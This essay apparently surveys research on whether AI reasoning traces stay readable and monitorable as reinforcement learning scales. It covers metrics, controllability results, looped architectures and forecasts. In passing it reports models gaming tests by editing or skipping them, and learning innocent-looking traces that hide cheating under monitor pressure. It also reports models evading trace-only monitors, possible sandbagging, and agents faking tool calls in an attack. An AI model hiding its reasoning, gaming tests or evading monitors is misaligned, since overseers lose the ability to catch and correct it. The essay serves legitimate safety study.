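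However, this measure checks only whether a trace stays in one language, so a trace could use "marinade" in a private sense or omit half its steps and still count as consistent English. The model had also learned from examples written by a model in the same family as R1, whose base model had seen a lot of Chinese and English text. A base model trained on one language might not drift in this way. DeepSeek notes that mixing was worst when the training questions came in several languages, so a developer could see more mixing after adding multilingual problems, even with no change in compute.

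DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second reinforcement learning stage for R1 because higher temperatures made the text incoherent. The incoherence appeared even though that stage lasted only 1,700 steps.

### Monitorability over OpenAI's frontier runs

OpenAI has published the largest-scale evidence from within training runs. Its December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full account of the work that OpenAI summarised in its post on evaluating monitorability, defines a score called g-mean²:

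g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have some property, and specificity is how often it leaves the other cases unflagged. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question, and a monitor reads the trace to decide whether the hint affected the answer. The table shows the scores of four hypothetical monitors.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | g-mean² |
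|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Flags at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. But the score depends on what the monitor can extract from a trace, so a capable monitor can score well on a trace that most people couldn't understand.

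OpenAI's researchers ran the full suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments on copies of two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1, saved during reinforcement learning. They found no material decline in monitorability on average. On some tasks, however, the traces became shorter as training went on, and monitorability fell. This agrees with another result from the paper, that longer traces are generally easier to monitor.

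Where OpenAI did find a loss of monitorability, the model seems to have been writing less, which could happen even if its English stayed plain. If a model used to write four sentences about a hint and now writes one, the monitor has less evidence, however clear that sentence is.

These results are the best evidence against a rapid loss of readability, because they come from real frontier runs and not from small models on school maths. If the saved copies reach back to the first tenth of each run, they also cover a full tenfold increase in RL compute. Copies from only the second half of a run would cover at most a doubling, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

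### Small models over 800 steps

Academic researchers can follow small models in more detail. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 800 steps on different kinds of problem, rewarding only accuracy and format. They measured g-mean² during training, mostly with hints. The table gives the average change for both models on science, code and general knowledge tests.

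| Training problems | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in every case, then mostly levelled off. Xiong and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of them *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which it also plateaued or regressed after early gains. The early figures probably overstate the gain, because they use the best point in the first 300 steps, which will be partly luck. Going from step 300 to step 800 is also an increase of less than half an order of magnitude.

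The training data affected monitorability more than the length of training did. Training on instruction-following tasks, which require the model to satisfy explicit constraints, gave some of the highest monitorability scores, and adding 600 steps of these tasks at the end of a run raised monitorability further. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its traces less monitorable on code. Monitorability had no consistent relation to accuracy, rising as the models improved in some areas and falling in others.

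In the first of two further experiments with the DeepSeek model and maths problems, Xiong and colleagues changed the maximum length of a response during training. Average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, while accuracy improved slightly. They suggest that a high limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning. This need not conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, which concerns how long a model reasons when it is used, not the limit during training.

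The other experiment changed the difficulty of the training problems. Average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 on a mixture, and 0.21 on hard problems, which the model had solved in at most half of 16 attempts. The model trained on hard problems also learned much less, because it rarely succeeded. Xiong and colleagues say that it made negligible gains in monitorability, not that it lost any, so the low score mostly reflects how little the model changed. Frontier developers may spend new compute on hard problems, but a larger model that solves them might behave differently.

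A rise in g-mean² doesn't necessarily mean that traces became more informative. Xiong and colleagues found that it went with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt from both the trace and the answer. Attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall. A model could therefore score well by mentioning whatever is in the prompt, including hints, while its trace matters less to the answer. The same team also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly tracked g-mean², which offers some reassurance about the metric.

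*FaithRL* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 15,000 questions did not meaningfully improve faithfulness. But the paper measures faithfulness by comparing each sentence of the trace with a reference solution, which tests whether the steps are correct more than whether they reflect the model's computation. The result is therefore little evidence either way on whether traces will stay readable, though it does show that outcome reward alone did not improve the steps.

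### Controllability fell more than tenfold

Models' ability to control their reasoning traces has changed a great deal as reinforcement learning increased. In OpenAI's March 2026 study, which used a test suite called CoT-Control, frontier models followed instructions about their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They are much better at controlling their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed instructions about its final output 61.9% of the time and instructions about its trace 2.7% of the time.

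Controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. It was also lower on harder problems and when models reasoned for longer, and higher in larger models. The researchers say the reason for low controllability is not well understood.

Longer traces may explain part of the fall. A model breaks a rule such as "never use this word" if it slips once anywhere in the trace. Suppose the chance of a slip stays at 1% per 100 tokens. The model then follows the rule in 90% of 1,000-token traces, 37% of 10,000-token traces and 5% of 30,000-token traces.

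The reward could also explain the fall in controllability. Outcome reward gives a model no credit for following instructions about its trace, so nothing preserves whatever ability it had after supervised fine-tuning. On this view, training ignores both controllability and readability, and the fall shows how far an ignored property can move. But a model can lose the ability to write in lowercase on request while its default style stays just as plain, so the size of the fall can't be used to predict how much readability will change.

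Lower controllability can make it harder to fix traces that have become difficult to follow. If a model ignores most instructions about its trace, telling it to write plainly is unlikely to work, and the developer would have to use training instead.

Even if the trend continued, nobody could measure it for much longer. A score of 0.1% on 13,000 tasks is 13 successes, and another tenfold fall would leave one or two.

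### Reading the next tenfold step from these results

The simplest forecast is that current trends will continue through the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with average monitorability changing little, monitorability falling on tasks where traces get shorter, and controllability staying close to zero. The results from o3 and GPT-5.1 are the best evidence for this forecast, but in 2026 OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence against it.

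Even before that decline, there was reason to doubt that a flat trend would continue. By the toy formula, a run the size of R1-Zero's could pick out a rare word only if it were worth about 0.7 percentage points, while a run ten times that size could pick out one worth 0.2. If few useful oddities are worth more than 0.7 points and many are worth between 0.2 and 0.7, the smaller run would show almost no drift and the larger one a lot, so a flat result at one scale can't rule out drift at a larger one.

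A slow decline is just as easy to miss. If g-mean² started at 0.72 and fell by 0.03 with each tenfold step, it would be 0.69 after one step and 0.63 after three. Noise in the 13 evaluations might hide the first drop, but the total drop would still matter to anyone relying on a monitor.

Developers are also unlikely to repeat the same run with ten times the compute. They may use longer attempts and harder problems, which were associated with lower monitorability in the small models, or add more varied tasks, which were associated with higher monitorability. A forecast for frontier models that ignores how developers use the compute could be wrong about whether monitorability rises or falls.

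The larger problem is that these scores mostly measure monitorability rather than readability. A monitor that only has to detect whether a hint affected an answer can do so from clipped, awkward text, as long as the text mentions the hint, so readability could fall for some time before g-mean² changed. Conversely, a fluent trace that never mentions the hint will score badly. The evidence that monitorability held steady through o3's training therefore doesn't conflict with what people have noticed about o3's vocabulary.

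The evidence on how wording changes within a training run comes from a small DeepSeek experiment. Language consistency gradually worsened in the version trained without a language reward and stayed stable in a separate version that had the reward from the start.

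## The 2026 decline at OpenAI and its competing explanations

OpenAI's monitorability scores barely changed during the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1, but they fell in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released from September, reveals less in its traces than earlier models did and has far more control over what it writes there. OpenAI attributes most of the change to rising capability. Critics suspect a change in the model's design, and later work at OpenAI suggests that training data and reinforcement learning itself also contributed. The cause matters for the forecast because only some of these factors grow with RL compute.

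### What the system cards report

OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports the results of its safety tests, with each major model. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published in March 2026, was the first to include controllability. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, that model followed instructions about its trace 0.3% of the time when the trace was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

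Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the Astra card's figures for three later models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Odds | Implied chance of a slip per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 1 to 58 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.6 to 1 | 5% |

The last column assumes a 1,000-token trace with independent slips. On that assumption, the slip rate halved with Sol, and Astra's rate was less than a third of Sol's. At a slip rate of 5%, Astra would still follow a rule throughout fewer than 1% of 10,000-token traces. Slips probably cluster in practice, so the true figure could be higher, but a model that can control a short trace may not be able to control a long one.

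Comparing traces of similar length may understate the difference between the models. Astra tends to write shorter traces, so a problem that takes it 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one that takes GPT-5.5 the same number. OpenAI found in March that models have less control on harder problems.

Monitorability also fell. OpenAI measured the share of misbehaviour caught by three kinds of monitor, which read only the trace, only the model's actions, or both. The trace-only monitor caught a smaller share with Astra than with earlier models. Its scores stayed close to Sol's, or nearly perfect, on some tests, and fell most on tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models.

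OpenAI can make such comparisons across several generations of models. It added results from its monitorability tests to the cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The o3 card also covers o1 on the tests that don't involve tools.

GPT-6 Astra evades monitors that read only the trace more often than Sol does, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading them in some tests. Monitors that also see a model's actions still catch most attempts. OpenAI otherwise found the two Astra models similar on most alignment tests.

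These results also depend on what counts as monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions together. By that definition, a model can remain fairly monitorable while its trace becomes less informative.

### Astra writes less, apparently in ordinary words

The main change is that Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models, which gives a monitor less evidence. Some of its transcripts from agent tests contain tool calls and no reasoning. When it does reason at length, monitors still do fairly well.

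Astra can write less because it can do more without a trace. The newsletter Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable solved 20% of such tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would solve about 68%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured this no-trace capability as a time horizon, which rates the difficulty of the maths problems a model can solve by how long they take a person. Astra's horizon without a trace was about 30 minutes, several times what would be expected from the trend across earlier OpenAI models. AISI had little time for the test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

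A fair test of readability would therefore exclude many more tasks for Astra. The remaining traces could be as clear as ever while a growing share of the model's work produces no text.

OpenAI doesn't mention gibberish, odd vocabulary or mixed languages in its published findings on Sol and Astra. Understanding AI says that Astra's shorter traces are "perhaps harder to interpret", which is more a guess about missing steps than a report of strange words. To test whether Astra could hide reasoning in unrelated text, OpenAI gave it maths problems to solve on the side that were hard enough to need written working. A monitor that looked for irrelevant maths found the working every time, and OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide necessary reasoning this way.

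This is decent evidence against a private code, but it isn't a direct measure of wording. OpenAI appears not to have published legibility or coverage scores for Astra, and it keeps the raw traces private, so outsiders can't check whether wording like o3's "marinade" has returned. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon's traces legible but harder to monitor, which suggests that the same thing may be happening at more than one company.

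### A more capable model needs fewer words

OpenAI first attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence with Astra. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave this explanation and ruled out changes in architecture and direct pressure on the trace, meaning training that rewards or penalises its content.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a broader account. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he describes three causes:

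- Models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning mixes with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the text they train on and the trace they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

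The last of these can happen even if nothing in the reward favours short traces. A weak model may need to write out three intermediate results to solve a problem. If a stronger model computes two of them internally, its trace shrinks to one line, which can still be in plain English.

Some of the decline at a given level of ability also comes from the developer's choices about cost. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation for each answer, which becomes expensive across millions of requests.

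General capability gains can't be the whole explanation, though. Models improved a lot between o1 and GPT-5.1 while monitorability hardly changed, and controllability was still only 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If any gain in intelligence made traces less informative, the decline should have started sooner and been more gradual. The source of the gain probably matters too. Between o1 and GPT-5, it seems to have been mostly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. These make the trace more useful to the model, but a better base model reduces the need for a trace.

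OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training and further scaling. The size of the drop still surprised many people who follow the subject, so some looked for a specific change in Astra that could explain it.

### Layers used more than once

One change was to the architecture. A language model normally passes information through each of its layers once before producing a token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers two or more times before it produces a token. Understanding AI illustrates the appeal with an example in which 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while taking up less memory.

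This matters to a reader because the computation between two tokens is invisible. If a model has L layers, passes through them k times per token and writes T tokens, the longest chain of steps it can carry out one after another is roughly

sequential steps = L × k × T

A hypothetical model with 100 layers has to carry out a calculation with 20,000 sequential steps.

| Passes per token | Sequential steps per token | Tokens needed |
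|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 |

Two passes halve the trace, and a hundred nearly eliminate it. The reduction would be smaller in real models, because much of their computation runs in parallel and a written token also stores a result for later use.

The Information reported at the start of September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth, and the first reactions were strongly negative. In *Red Alert* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He had worked on an independent investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and he pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' traces.

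Within hours Pachocki replied that "the depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Several critics then softened their view. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the statement great news and the increase in hidden computation minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he feared a gradual move towards many loops.

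Pachocki's statement leaves some room for a larger effect because it compares Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model, rather than with Sol, which is the relevant comparison for the decline. "Within a factor of two" covers anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double it. If Sol had half and Astra had double, depth would have risen fourfold between them. OpenAI hasn't published the depth of Sol or Astra. Its researchers accept that recurrent depth has some effect on Astra's monitorability but maintain that it is small.

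The timing supports them in part. Recurrent depth arrived with Astra, so it didn't cause the earlier rise in controllability from 1.7% to 16.1% with Sol. That was an 11-fold increase in odds, compared with an 8-fold increase from Sol to Astra. The architecture more plausibly explains part of the increase in no-trace capability, because extra computation before each token is what a model needs to answer without writing out its reasoning.

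The critics' remaining objection is that developers have a reason to add more loops, since the technique makes models cheaper to run for a given ability, and a reader of the traces wouldn't necessarily notice when they did. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The three wrote afterwards that the monitorability of frontier models was degrading. They link their dismissal to their work on this issue, while OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information.

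### OpenAI's study of four factors

Sol and Astra differ in many ways at once, so comparing the released models can't show which change caused the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examines four factors separately. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers followed changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Korbak, who had left OpenAI by then, is a co-author.

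The study uses two proxies for monitorability: no-trace capability and controllability.

| Factor | What OpenAI found | A possible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base models that predict text better also reason better without a trace | Each token's computation covers more of the solution |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace | The model carries out more steps before it writes |
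| Reinforcement learning | It can increase controllability | The model practises tasks that mix reasoning with supervised messages |
| Model-generated data | It can increase controllability | The model learns from text that already follows instructions closely |

The mechanisms in the last column are conjectures, though Pachocki suggests much the same one for reinforcement learning.

The findings divide the decline into two parts. Pretraining and architecture let a model leave out steps, which shortens the trace without necessarily changing its style. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data give the model more control over the steps it does write. Neither effect is the slow drift into strange language that the erosion argument predicts. Neither proxy would detect that drift either, since a model with low scores on both could still write a trace full of words like "lantern" and "marinade".

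OpenAI describes the two measures as imperfect proxies, and there are several reasons to agree. A model that could solve a problem silently may write its reasoning down anyway, where a monitor can read it. Controllability tests measure whether a model can change its trace when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at getting past monitors.

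The proxies are also hard to separate. Korbak wrote that controllability correlated strongly with no-trace capability over several generations of OpenAI models. This is natural, because a model told to write about something other than the question can obey and still answer correctly only if it works out the answer outside its trace. A model that needs its trace has to disobey or give up on the problem. Better pretraining could therefore raise controllability indirectly, by making the model less dependent on its trace.

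Even so, OpenAI concludes that the two proxies together indicate that future, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. This is a stronger statement than the company made in 2025, and OpenAI has more data than any other developer and a commercial reason to play the problem down.

### Training data written by models

Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, and OpenAI's study links such data to greater controllability. Training on this text could also affect wording, since Wang and colleagues showed with "chicken" that a word can acquire a private function simply because it has that role in the training data.

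The most obvious way training data could affect controllability is through final answers, because models follow instructions about their answers far more reliably than instructions about their traces. A new model trained on many polished answers that follow instructions closely may carry some of that obedience into its reasoning. The subject matter of the data could also have an effect. Public text now includes much discussion of how companies monitor traces, so a model can learn from pretraining that somebody reads its reasoning. OpenAI has not shown that this happened with Astra.

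Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide some outside evidence that training documents can reduce monitorability. They worked with three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors, one because the traces were compressed, one because it was trained against a monitor, and one because it was fine-tuned on synthetic documents, which are texts written to teach a model something about the world. They then gave each model further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output, and monitorability improved in all three.

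Their reward draws on mutual information, which in this case is

I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z)

where z is the trace, y is the output, H(y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(y | z) is what remains afterwards. Suppose a model repairs a function half the time and cheats the other half. A trace that always reads "the approach from last time works here too" leaves the reader with the full bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If the trace names the approach, it is one bit. The method doesn't need a monitor to grade the trace, which avoids teaching the model to please one.

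These models had deliberately damaged traces, so the experiments don't show what happened inside OpenAI's training. But they make it plausible that data alone, with no additional reinforcement learning, can change how much a reader can learn from a trace, and that some of the change is reversible. Mutual information also doesn't depend on wording, so a trace in a consistent private code would score as high as one in English if the code distinguished the outputs equally well.

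### Can reinforcement learning raise controllability?

The finding about reinforcement learning is the hardest to reconcile with earlier evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, but in November it reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Korbak saw controllability rise as Astra's reinforcement learning continued, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

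The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since "can increase" allows for runs in which it falls. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the direction changed.

The most likely explanation for the decline is the kind of task used in training. The March result on training came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Frontier models now also train on long agent tasks, where they send messages, call tools and respond to instructions from several sources. If the same weights produce the supervised messages and the trace, practice at controlling the messages may improve control over the trace. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that in small models, the training data affected monitorability more than the number of steps did.

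Trace length could explain part of the difference in measured controllability, since a shorter trace gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake. Training a model to reason more briefly would therefore raise its measured controllability without improving its skill. But Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 were compared on traces of similar length, so length can't explain most of the difference between them.

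The base model may matter too. In OpenAI's March study, larger models had higher controllability, and a model that can solve a problem without using its reasoning trace can write something else there. Reinforcement learning might lower controllability in a model that depends on its trace and raise it in one that doesn't. A floor effect would add to this, because controllability near 0.2% can hardly fall further.

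Accidental grading of the traces is another possible explanation. OpenAI has disclosed that it unintentionally graded traces while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them, and GPT-5.5 wasn't affected. OpenAI's researchers don't believe direct pressure on the trace caused Astra's decline. Indirect pressure, through the messages Pachocki mentions, is much harder to rule out.

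OpenAI's researchers are trying to find out whether they can reverse the increase in controllability in future runs. Some control might help with readability, since a highly controllable model would probably comply more often if a developer told it to write plainly. But when OpenAI prompted Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, monitors did no better at catching it exploit flaws in its tests.

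The reversal also weakens forecasts that only extend a past trend. A forecast extending the March result would have shown controllability approaching zero as RL compute grew, but within six months OpenAI reported 60.9%.

### Pretraining improved at the same time

Base models have also improved while RL compute grew, and OpenAI has published their log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts, on average, text it hasn't seen in training. Lower is better. It is the logarithm of the perplexity used earlier to measure how far trained models had moved from their base, but here the text is a fixed held-out sample, so it measures the base model's skill.

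In late 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers use log-perplexity as a common measure. He wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once they reached a value of about 0.76, and that he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, measured on OpenAI's test text with the same tokenizer, and placed the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

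| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|
| 0.819 | 44% |
| 0.76 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 51% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms. Small differences between them compound over a text. A model at 0.76 would assign a typical 100-token passage about 365 times the probability that a model at 0.819 would.

OpenAI's figures changed little from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the much larger GPT-4.5 scored better. They began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. OpenAI uses an even better model internally.

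Together with the monitorability results, this history looks like a rough natural experiment. For most of the period when the base models did not improve, RL compute grew by perhaps a factor of ten with each generation, and monitorability stayed about the same. When the base models started to improve, the models became more capable without a trace and monitorability fell. That fits OpenAI's finding that lower log-perplexity improves reasoning without a trace, and it suggests that pretraining did more than RL compute to shorten Astra's traces.

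The match is loose, however. Controllability was still low at GPT-5.5, after the base models had begun to improve. OpenAI also changed its architecture, data and reinforcement learning tasks over the same months.

The log-perplexity figures depend on the test text and on how the tokenizer divides it, and OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out text. Comparing figures across companies would require a common test set and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per byte.

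If pretraining is the main cause, it affects readability in two opposing ways. A base model that predicts human text better should be less likely to drift from ordinary language in its traces. But it also needs fewer words, so its traces could be as clear as before while covering a smaller part of its reasoning.

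## What researchers forecast, and how developers' choices change the forecast

Researchers who expect trace reading to stop working may mean that the wording will become strange, that models will write less, or that readers will no longer be able to trust the text, and many don't say which. Hardly any give a probability. Most leave out what developers might do to the traces, which could matter as much as the growth in RL compute.

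### Early warnings about wording

Korbak and 40 colleagues published the best-known warning in July 2025. They gave two reasons why traces are useful. On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down, because a long chain of steps doesn't fit into the computation behind a single token. On easier tasks, models tend to write it down anyway. Neither reason ensures that people can follow the text, because its readability depends on habits from pretraining.

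They named further scaling of reinforcement learning as one threat to those habits. Earlier methods trained models almost entirely on data that people had written or rated, but outcome rewards lack this human influence. They cited studies from 2020 and 2022 in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. They didn't say how much compute would cause such drift. As far as outsiders can tell, large models have since shown only mild forms of it, such as R1-Zero's mixed languages and o3's odd vocabulary.

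Their warnings about the other kinds of loss have been more accurate so far. They expected that fewer tasks would need a trace as models learned to do more in their activations, and that advanced models might hide their reasoning to avoid detection. Astra does far more without a trace than its predecessors, and it sometimes evades monitors that read only the trace.

The essay *How AI is learning to think in secret* makes a more confident forecast about wording, comparing traces to Old English. King Alfred translated Boethius in 891, and every generation since has understood its parents and children, yet modern readers can't understand his translation. If traces change this way, comparing each model with the one before it will always show a small, harmless difference.

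The analogy is weaker for models than for people, because a developer can start each new base model from ordinary language by pretraining it on human text. But developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which passes on changes in wording. No published study has measured wording over enough generations of models to test the forecast.

### Forecasts after Astra

Pachocki, who had signed the 2025 paper, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He cited how much models write and how far readers can trust it, not strange wording. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded trace-only monitors even better in some tests, which partly supports his view.

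Pachocki doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. He hopes that OpenAI can find ways to make traces more informative, and that monitors can learn to read the network's activations as well as its text. Until then, he expects that a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more pessimistic. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), he wrote that if rising capability alone explains why Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, trace monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless somebody actively improves it, and might not last six months. Developers will keep making models more capable, so in that case monitoring would keep getting harder.

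Mowshowitz suspected another cause, because the drop was much larger than past trends suggested. OpenAI's November study partly supports this, since it linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to greater control over traces. If there was another cause, some of the decline may be reversible. But he thought that, whatever the cause, traces would very probably stop serving their present purpose within a year.

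That forecast runs to September 2027 and is about whether traces can be trusted, so a trace in perfect English that left out the model's plan for sabotage would count as a failure. Part of the failure has arguably happened already, because OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming on a test.

### Arguments over reasoning outside text

A model could also move most of its reasoning into its activations, which critics call neuralese. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecasters published in 2025, places this step in March 2027. Thomas Larsen initially thought Astra's recurrent depth had brought the step forward.

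The attraction is a better model for the same money, so Mowshowitz doubts that companies will stop at a small number of loops.

Some people at OpenAI also think that keeping traces readable is the wrong goal. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam, who argued that trace reading was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop and that work on understanding models should go far beyond it. Another employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year tools for reading a model's internals would be at least as good as trace monitors in every respect.

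Ryan Greenblatt doubted that such tools would work well within a year. He thought they might overtake trace monitors in that time, but only because the traces had lost nearly all their value. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation added that even if trace monitoring will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement.

The opponents had a concrete example in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents faked some of their tool calls. Greenblatt pointed out that with extensive hidden reasoning, the agents could have built an elaborate false record without revealing the deception in their text. Alex Mallen worried that once groups of agents communicate through activations, returning to models that think in ordinary language would be very expensive.

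The forecast depends mainly on how many loops a developer can train successfully. Mowshowitz quotes one researcher who thought Astra was quite unlikely to make anywhere near 100 passes per token, because such models are hard to train. RL compute has little direct effect on the number of loops, since a developer could add loops without more reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a trace for looking innocent

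All these forecasts depend on how developers treat the trace. The most obvious intervention is to penalise a model when its trace shows that it intends to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

They first showed why a developer would be tempted. During the training of a frontier model, two cheats spread to nearly every coding task. The model either quit the program before all the tests had run or made the tests skip themselves. A GPT-4o monitor that read the traces and actions caught 95% of these cheats, while one that read only the actions caught 60%.

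They then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid its changes to them. With no pressure on the trace, the model cheated more and more, and its trace mentioned the cheating nearly every time.

When researchers added a trace monitor's verdict to the reward, the model at first became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the monitor. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating at a significant rate.

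Those traces were easy to follow, and a judge who scored only legibility could have given them full marks, but they gave a monitor much less information than before. Direct pressure can therefore keep traces readable while making them much less useful for monitoring.

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly weaker or more expensive models, to avoid putting strong pressure on traces. They also warn that developers put a weaker pressure on traces if they use a monitor to find flaws in training tasks and fix only those, because the cheats that remain will be the ones the monitor misses. They had not seen evidence of this effect.

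### Accidental grading in 2026

Developers have also accidentally put pressure on traces. In some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the language models that graded attempts could see the traces. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, graders saw the traces in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

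OpenAI had reason to think the mistake did little harm. The graders' access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found this mostly convincing. Its reviewer said that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that the accident had raised. The remaining worry is that a very small effect on each reward can add up over a huge run. The reviewer illustrated this with a guess of ten trillion training tokens:

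10 trillion tokens × 1.5% graded with the trace × 1% of grades changed by it = 1.5 billion tokens

That is more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had taught the models to leave out worrying things, such as a desire for power, at about 3%. Monitorability scores might not show this, because a model could stop mentioning such goals and write the rest of its trace as before.

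If the same mistake occurred in the same share of a run 100 times as large, it would affect 150 billion tokens. To keep the accidental pressure constant, a developer would have to make fewer mistakes as its runs grew. OpenAI has since built a system that scans its training runs for such mistakes.

Redwood's earlier post on Anthropic, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, warns that later models could partly inherit hidden reasoning if developers use the affected models' traces to begin training them. The larger the share of a new model's early reasoning examples that comes from older models, the less researchers can learn from its traces about the effects of reinforcement learning alone.

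### Training traces to be informative

Developers can also reward a trace for telling the reader something. Bakker and Anwar turn mutual information into a reward for each attempt. For an output y with trace z, given a prompt x, it is

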